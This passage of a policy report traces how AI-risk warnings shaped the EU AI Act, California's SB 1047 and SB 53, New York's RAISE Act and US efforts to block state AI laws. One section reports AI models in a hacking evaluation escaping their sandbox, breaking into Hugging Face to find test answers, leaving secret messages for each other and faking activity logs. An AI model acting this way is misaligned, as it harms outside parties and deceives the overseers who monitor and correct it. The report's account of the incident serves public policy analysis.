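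- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

None of this requires a licence to train a model, let alone a pause.

Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. Kutterer traces the idea of a computing threshold to AI governance researchers, and cites a July 2023 paper on frontier models that suggested 10<sup>26</sup> as a simple sign of potentially dangerous capabilities. She expects any fixed number to become outdated, because smaller models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones. She also notes that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, including bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. The Commission can change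 the threshold, but computing power remains a poor guide to harms that smaller models also cause.

### Did the warnings add to the law or displace something?

Kutterer thinks debate about existential risk "likely played a role" in the systemic-risk rules. She names two other influences, the rush to finish and the EU's law on online platforms, which already required the largest platforms to assess systemic risks. The December text reflects some of the warnings about existential risk, mentioning models that copy themselves, escape human control or help people make weapons. But the same passage also covers discrimination, disinformation and privacy, and the widest chain reaction it describes would affect "an entire city", far short of extinction.

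Kayser-Bril observes that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. He treats the later addition of such risks as a diversion, but the negotiators who added them kept the law's requirements for high-risk uses. ChatGPT would probably have led to some rules for models even without the warnings, since governments had started work on such rules in 2022. The warnings better explain why the strictest duties depend on a model's power.

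That choice narrowed the law in one respect. Parliament's June draft would have made every developer of a foundation model look for risks to rights and democracy, whereas the final Act requires a systemic-risk assessment only for the most powerful models. The three governments' opposition to binding duties on any model is enough to explain why Parliament got less than it asked for, though a critic could blame the focus on frontier AI for exempting smaller models from that assessment.

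Stronger evidence of displacement appeared in 2025, when experts drafted a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. In March, Benifei (2025) and others who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in protest. Fortune (2025), which published the letter, reported that the draft had made tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation voluntary. The lawmakers thought the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with what developers must assess. Capability decides which models are covered, but their developers must then assess the harm those models do to present-day society. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act left systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category, which would make this kind of dispute likely.

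The draft code fits the diversion claim better than the Act does, because its drafters demoted tests for present harms. But the lawmakers' complaint does not establish why the drafters did this, and companies had their own reasons to want fewer compulsory tests. Brando Benifei and fellow member Michael McNamara later welcomed the final code as a "compromise" that gave a first level of protection, but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

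### The digital omnibus

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. On November 19 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws that would postpone the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start the next summer. These duties cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and are the Act's main protection against biased or unreliable AI in areas such as employment.

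The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once it had confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, or on a final deadline if that came first. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Parliament approved the agreed text on June 16, 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

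| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | December 2, 2026 |
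| The Act's original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter on general-purpose models kept its application date. The Commission was also preparing to enforce it. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on draft rules for how officials would access and evaluate models.

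Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer than the delay. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Under the old timetable, a company that began selling a hiring tool in mid-2027 would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the tool to private employers after December 2027 without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

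### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives mainly practical reasons for the delay. The standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance. The Commission argued that starting on time would therefore raise costs and slow innovation. It also presented the omnibus as part of a wider programme to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that the AI changes could save €297 million to €433 million.

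The Commission maintained that the delay would not lower protection, because the Act would still cover the same systems and impose the same substantive requirements. People whom such a system treats unfairly before the new dates will find this hard to accept. The Commission also did not prepare a full impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing.

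Kayser-Bril links the weakening of the Act to von der Leyen's speech, writing that she pushed to water down much of the law "a few months later". The Commission did soften its position on models in November 2023, under pressure from the three governments, but the omnibus came 26 months after the speech. The omnibus also seems to have had a different origin. Earlier in the same speech, before she reached AI, von der Leyen promised to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 percent and announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on competitiveness, so she was already pursuing lighter regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction.

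The omnibus delayed the main duties on present harms by 12 to 16 months and left those on frontier models in place. That outcome fits the diversion claim, but the two sets of rules depend on different institutions. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself and had a finished code of practice for them, while the high-risk duties still needed work from standards bodies and national governments. Lawmakers also used the omnibus to add the ban on intimate images and child abuse material, which suggests they had not lost interest in present harms.

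A critic who claims diversion would have to show that work on frontier models delayed preparations for the high-risk rules. Some suspicion is reasonable, since in November 2025 the Commission was still writing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, months after the code for models was ready. But the Act scheduled the duties for models to start a year before the high-risk rules, so officials had reason to finish that work first.

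The competitiveness argument failed to stop the duties on frontier models in 2023 but helped to delay the high-risk duties in 2026. The number of companies affected may explain the difference better than fear of extinction does. The stricter model duties apply to a handful of developers, while the high-risk duties apply to businesses across the European economy, many of them small.

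## California's catastrophic-risk bills and the argument for waiting

California's legislature has passed two bills specifically about AI catastrophes, so the state is a more direct test of the distortion claim than Europe, where frontier models were one subject among many. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, less than a year after the extinction statement. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill also by Wiener.

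### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, and that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

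Developers would have had to guard against "critical harms", which the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws, defines as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
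- other harms of comparable severity.

A country would survive any of these, so a legislator could vote for the bill without believing that AI might end humanity.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. It would then have had to undergo yearly outside audits, provide a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.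 A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules, and a court could have awarded damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, or $10 million if that computation cost $100 million. For later violations, the maximum would have been 30 percent.

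The bill would not have required a licence to train a model, and its conditional ban on release was the closest it came to a pause. According to a defence of the bill in a California State Assembly document, the requirements were "not onerous" because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures, and the models that open-source developers downloaded would contain no kill switch.

### The objections and Newsom's veto

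OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised SB 1047 and had lobbyists working on it, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg. Wiener replied that the spending thresholds would exempt most startups. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and that some technology executives called them "science fiction". Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, told the site in September 2026 that he had no regrets because regulation belonged at the federal level. That month he was also asking Chinese companies about kill switches, which the bill would have required American companies to have.

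Anthropic was ambivalent. After it helped shape late amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. He later told KQED, a public broadcaster, that the company had worried that precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date.

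Some of these people doubted the danger, and others doubted the bill. If the danger is imaginary, no rule is needed. If it may be real but is poorly understood, a government can wait or collect evidence. If the bill covers the wrong models, waiting won't help, and the legislature should write a different bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might be justified.

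His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill held large models to strict standards even for their most basic functions, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument in Brussels ten months earlier. Regulating by use works well for hiring software but badly for biological weapons, because a chatbot that can explain how to make one is dangerous wherever a company deploys it.

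Newsom also wanted any law to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with the technology. The bill partly met this demand, because a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. Newsom was also worried about innovation, and had opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

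Newsom's veto message does not mention extinction, a pause or China, which is evidence against two versions of the distortion claim, escalation and the all-or-nothing route. A critic could still argue that years of talk about rogue superintelligence made a bill about cyberattacks and weapons sound like science fiction, and the letter from Congress gives this some support. But Newsom rejected the science-fiction objection in writing, and the bill probably would not have existed without worry about catastrophe. In the month before the veto, he had also signed more than a dozen bills on what he called specific, known risks, so SB 1047 had not kept those bills from becoming law.

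### The case for waiting and the evidence dilemma

A legislature that acts early has to guess which systems will be dangerous and which precautions will work. If it guesses wrong, companies pay for useless precautions and the public wrongly believes it is protected. The rule may then be hard to replace because companies have organised themselves around it. Evidence about AI is also accumulating quickly, so a rule written two years from now may be much better than one written today. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 on these grounds for leaving room to build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

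Waiting is sensible if the expected improvement in the rule outweighs the harm an early rule would have prevented in the meantime. This condition often holds for ordinary products, which tend to cause small harms before large ones. It is harder to show that it holds for the harms SB 1047 targeted, because even a single mass-casualty attack would be a disaster.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment, applies it to California. A premature response could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks.

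In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence to delay regulation, and they worry that doubt about warnings of future AI serves the AI industry. Kayser-Bril also uses the example of tobacco executives, but concludes that the warnings themselves serve the industry. Casper and his co-authors propose that the first rules produce evidence by requiring companies to study and disclose risks.

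This weakens the case for waiting but doesn't refute it. Someone who thinks the evidence is too thin to justify a ban on releasing models has no obvious reason to oppose a duty to report accidents, since the reports would improve that evidence. The duty has drawbacks, but they are much smaller than those of a mistaken ban.

Newsom ended up close to this position. After the veto he convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They counted historical analysis, modelling and simulation as evidence alongside empirical research, so the state would not have to wait for a disaster before it had evidence to act on. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53, previously a smaller bill, to follow their recommendations, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced in July 2025.

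### What survived in SB 53

The table compares the vetoed bill with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large" developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training computation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the heavier duties apply only to large developers |
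| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Large developers publish a plan and must follow it, but largely choose what it contains |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessment |
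| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raised the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
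| Whistleblowers | Protected all employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Computing providers | Had to identify large customers | No duties |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Apart from this requirement, most of the duties that would have let the state check or stop a company disappeared, leaving duties to disclose. Legislators also narrowed the disclosure duties before passing the bill. An earlier version would have made developers reveal whether they could shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis from mid-2025. Another Assembly analysis, from September, records late amendments that cut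 the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that companies must report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own plans. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 only requires companies to disclose what they intend to do.

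SB 53 kept the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most. It selects models by computing power, at the same threshold, and so leaves out the small, specialised models he had warned about. He could reasonably answer that a badly targeted disclosure rule does less damage than a badly targeted ban. But that would mean he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered, and that his veto message emphasised the wrong objection. Industry opposition is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for why SB 53 dropped the heavier duties.

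### The first year of SB 53

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. It ran them on an isolated system whose only route out was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, having reasoned that the answers to their test might be there. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

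The Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. The one category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore overstates the exclusion, which applies only to this category.

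Later that month METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. These findings make the decision that no report was due more debatable than it seemed at the hearing. For a report to be due, however, the state would still have had to conclude that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

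Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text supports that. Reportable incidents included those caused by a model's autonomous behaviour or the critical failure of technical controls, provided they "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack, partly because its ban on release exempted models that a company was using only for training or reasonable evaluation. The duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and audits had no such exemption, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, thinks mandatory audits could have helped.

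A law intended to produce evidence had therefore failed to capture some of the most important evidence of its first year. METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity and excluded the company's own safeguards and response. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first annual summary of incidents, which will be anonymous, isn't due until January 2027.

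Supporters of waiting can point out that the attack killed nobody and that politicians responded within weeks. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. On September 9 Newsom signed two laws that create a register of AI auditors by 2029 and set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). These laws regulate auditors, while SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo an audit every year. Nine days later LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he had ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill.

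Evidence did improve the rules, but California got it because a third party was attacked and happened to notice. Even after this evidence emerged, some still argued for waiting. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the auditing laws because national and international AI standards were still developing.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York also began with stricter plans. State assemblyman Alex Bores's RAISE Act had stiffer fines than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in 2025, and required companies to report potential harm as well as actual harm, according to Winshell. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that under the RAISE Act the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a qualification that California's law lacks.

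According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted resemble California's in their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired both. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. The warnings about catastrophic risk did not prevent legislation in any of these three states, but the laws they may have encouraged require little that leading companies had not already promised.

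### Did Anthropic use fear to capture the regulators?

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech in *Import AI 431* in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid" of it (Clark, 2025). He wanted a system of transparency in place before a crisis, not a halt, and he wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and child safety and to publish details about models with the wrong goals.

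David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Fortune (2026), reporting on his renewed accusation the next August, explains his claim that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. The dispute was also about who should regulate AI. Axios' *New AI battle* notes that the White House had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws, while Anthropic had opposed it and then endorsed SB 53.

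A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups. He said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, since many were its customers. He preferred a national standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He responded to the argument that state laws would hand China the lead by saying that the real danger was selling China advanced American chips.

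Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, and Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, well over the revenue threshold for that category. Since the law's main burdens fall on Anthropic, which supported it, and not on small competitors, it would be a poor way for Anthropic to eliminate them.

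Sacks has a better case if the companies harmed are other large ones. Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it already followed, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had done little safety work. But the advantage is small, because Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. This doesn't establish whether Clark's fear was sincere, since a person can fear a technology and also work for a company that profits from that fear.

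Sacks and Kayser-Bril both accuse AI companies of exploiting fear, but Kayser-Bril thinks this helps the companies avoid binding rules, while Sacks thinks it helps them obtain such rules. In California, Kayser-Bril's account fits OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, and Sacks's fits Anthropic, which gave SB 1047 qualified support and endorsed SB 53. Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, so signing it evidently did not commit a company to either strategy.

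Both critics could be right about different rules if the warnings led to too much regulation of frontier developers and too little of present harms. California is a poor example of this, since SB 53 is light and the state kept passing laws on deepfakes and other present harms. OpenAI's change of position also fits neither critic's account well. The company asked for a stronger SB 53 only after its own models had attacked another company, more than three years after its chief executive had signed a warning about extinction.

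## The attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Congress nearly made laws like it unenforceable. The proposed moratorium would have suspended state AI rules without supplying federal ones, which is the closest American lawmakers have come to calling for no regulation of AI. Supporters gave their reasons in testimony, committee papers and public statements, so we can check whether those reasons included warnings about extinction.

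### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In June 2024, Thierer (2024) proposed a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He put the proposal to a House working group in April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). He would have preferred Congress to override state AI rules outright, but he doubted that members could agree on what a federal framework should contain. A moratorium would avoid that disagreement. His version would have limited new federal rules as well as state and local ones.

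The House adopted only the part about states. It would have barred states from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explained that this meant laws aimed specifically at AI. General laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still have applied. The ban would also have covered AI laws that states had already passed. The House passed the budget bill containing the ban by a single vote on May 22, 2025.

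The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, a federal programme that pays states to extend broadband. The revised text, summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. States that took the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI restrictions for ten years. The committee called this voluntary, since a state could keep its laws by declining the money. Opponents feared that the wording also put states' existing broadband money at risk.

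Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected on behalf of children and of musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. She withdrew her support the next day, saying that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

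That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the provision was probably lost once the compromise had collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Five months later he told Fox News that discussions about a new version were continuing and that the White House was driving them.

### The reasons supporters gave

Supporters' most common complaint was that companies would face 50 different sets of rules. Thierer, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. He asked members to imagine someone trying to build an AI product in a dorm room or garage and facing hundreds of conflicting definitions and liability threats. Large companies can pay lawyers to deal with that more easily than small ones. Some Democrats shared the worry. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado endorsed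 the moratorium, although he had signed one of the broadest state AI laws a year earlier.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, later estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

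China came up nearly as often. The Senate committee mentioned China in the title of its summary. In November 2025, President Trump wrote that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", as MeriTalk reported. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Speaker Johnson and four other Republican leaders gave beating China as a reason for Congress to act.

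Some reasons were more partisan. Trump accused states of trying to produce "Woke AI", and Vice President J.D. Vance wanted to stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute defended the moratorium as a way to get federal rules written, arguing that members of Congress can avoid hard decisions as long as they can point to states that are legislating. The Senate rejected the moratorium, so this prediction has not been tested.

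The table sorts five supporters' statements by the reasons they contain. One is *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation*, a 2025 opinion article in the National Law Review.

| Statement | 50 sets of rules | Small firms | China or other rivals | Extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, testimony, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned, but calls European and state rules "fear-based" |
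| Senate Commerce Committee, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| National Law Review, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treats uncontrollable superintelligence as a story suited to fiction |
| Trump, post quoted by MeriTalk, November 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Republican leaders, House Judiciary Committee, March 2026 | Only a wish for "certainty" | No | Yes | Not mentioned |

None of the five accepts the warnings and argues that America must therefore build the dangerous technology first, as the escalation route would require. The Senate committee came closest when it wrote that the leading country in AI would shape the century's global order, but it was worried about who would hold AI's power and did not suggest that AI might escape everyone's control. None of the five mentions a pause in AI development either, so these statements don't support the all-or-nothing route.

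Supporters of the moratorium did sometimes dismiss people as alarmists. The Senate committee's summary quotes Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, in which he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, argues in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that scare tactics crowd out reasoned debate, and it blames talk of existential risk for some of the most extreme proposals. But supporters usually treated every worry about AI as alarmism. The rules that Thierer called "fear-based" included European technology regulation in general. The *National Law Review* article, which appeared a week after the Senate vote, equally dismisses fears about mass unemployment and disinformation.

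Critics' best evidence is the history of the moratorium proposal. Thierer proposed it while California was considering SB 1047, and Reason reported that he singled out the bill as egregiously bad because it would give a new state division sweeping powers over advanced AI. His moratorium was meant to block any new general-purpose AI regulator, and the pause letter had also called for new regulators, among other things. The warnings about existential risk therefore seem to have inspired some of the proposals Thierer wanted to stop.

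They are unlikely to explain why the House voted for the moratorium. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, and Thierer cited the veto to the subcommittee as a sign that Democrats also saw the danger of overreach. Bills about catastrophe were also a small part of state activity on AI. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while a congressional office later named three in its list of the leading state laws on frontier safety. A company that wanted relief from rules on hiring software or chatbots had reason to support the moratorium even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

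### The reasons opponents gave

The coalition against the moratorium was unusually broad, and most of its members talked about harms AI was already causing. More than 140 organisations, from universities to labour unions, signed an open letter against it. In *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, from the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak, who helps run the research group, said the harms were "no longer theoretical" and mentioned children's use of AI, the treatment of workers, and flaws in privacy and security. She also pointed to social media, which legislators had found almost impossible to regulate once its business models were established.

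Conservatives had two further objections. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the provision because it would take away the states' power to protect their citizens. Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri were most concerned about children. Hawley told Fox News that he agreed with calls for one national standard and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who also helped block the moratorium, thought Congress should pass far fewer laws of any kind and distrusted AI experts because they had "vested interests".

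Some opponents of the moratorium raised fears of much more powerful AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium. In June 2025 she said she would have voted no, because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and it was dangerous to tie the states' hands. The bill had passed the House by one vote, so her opposition would have mattered. Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, argued similarly in the *New York Times* the same week that ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

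These warnings therefore supported keeping regulation. They probably did not decide the outcome, because the senator who ended the compromise by changing her mind was concerned about children and musicians. Her objection didn't depend on how dangerous future AI might be.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 280 state legislators, including some Republicans, wrote to oppose it. Matsui and 80 other House Democrats also wrote to oppose it, calling it an attempt to "quietly jam through" a rejected idea. According to MeriTalk, opponents wanted to save state protections for children and workers, and state rules on deepfakes, discrimination and the environmental effects of data centres. House Republicans had given up the attempt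 by early December.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11 told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also used the broadband programme again: states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An order can direct government lawyers to sue, but a court still has to agree that a state law is invalid.

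Five days after the order, the conservative Heritage Foundation published *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary by one of its visiting researchers that used competition with China to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a country wins the AI race by getting its people to use AI, as well as by inventing it first. China's government can order people to use it, but Americans have to be persuaded. Dorsey cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, 81 percent of respondents said laws governing responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI.

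If regulation builds trust and trust leads to adoption, suspending state rules will slow America down. Dorsey accepts that conflicting state laws might hinder innovation, but wants Congress to pass federal standards before preempting the state laws that conflict with them. Preempting state laws before those standards exist would leave families exposed to chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for minors. Dorsey's order reverses the American Enterprise Institute's, in which blocking state laws comes first and the resulting pressure produces federal rules.

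The claim that regulation would increase adoption is weak, because people who tell a survey that they would trust regulated AI may not use it more, and many people use products they distrust. The argument that Congress should agree on a standard before it preempts state laws does not depend on that claim. If Congress preempts first and then fails to agree on a standard, the public has neither state nor federal protection, and Thierer himself proposed a moratorium because Congress might not agree.

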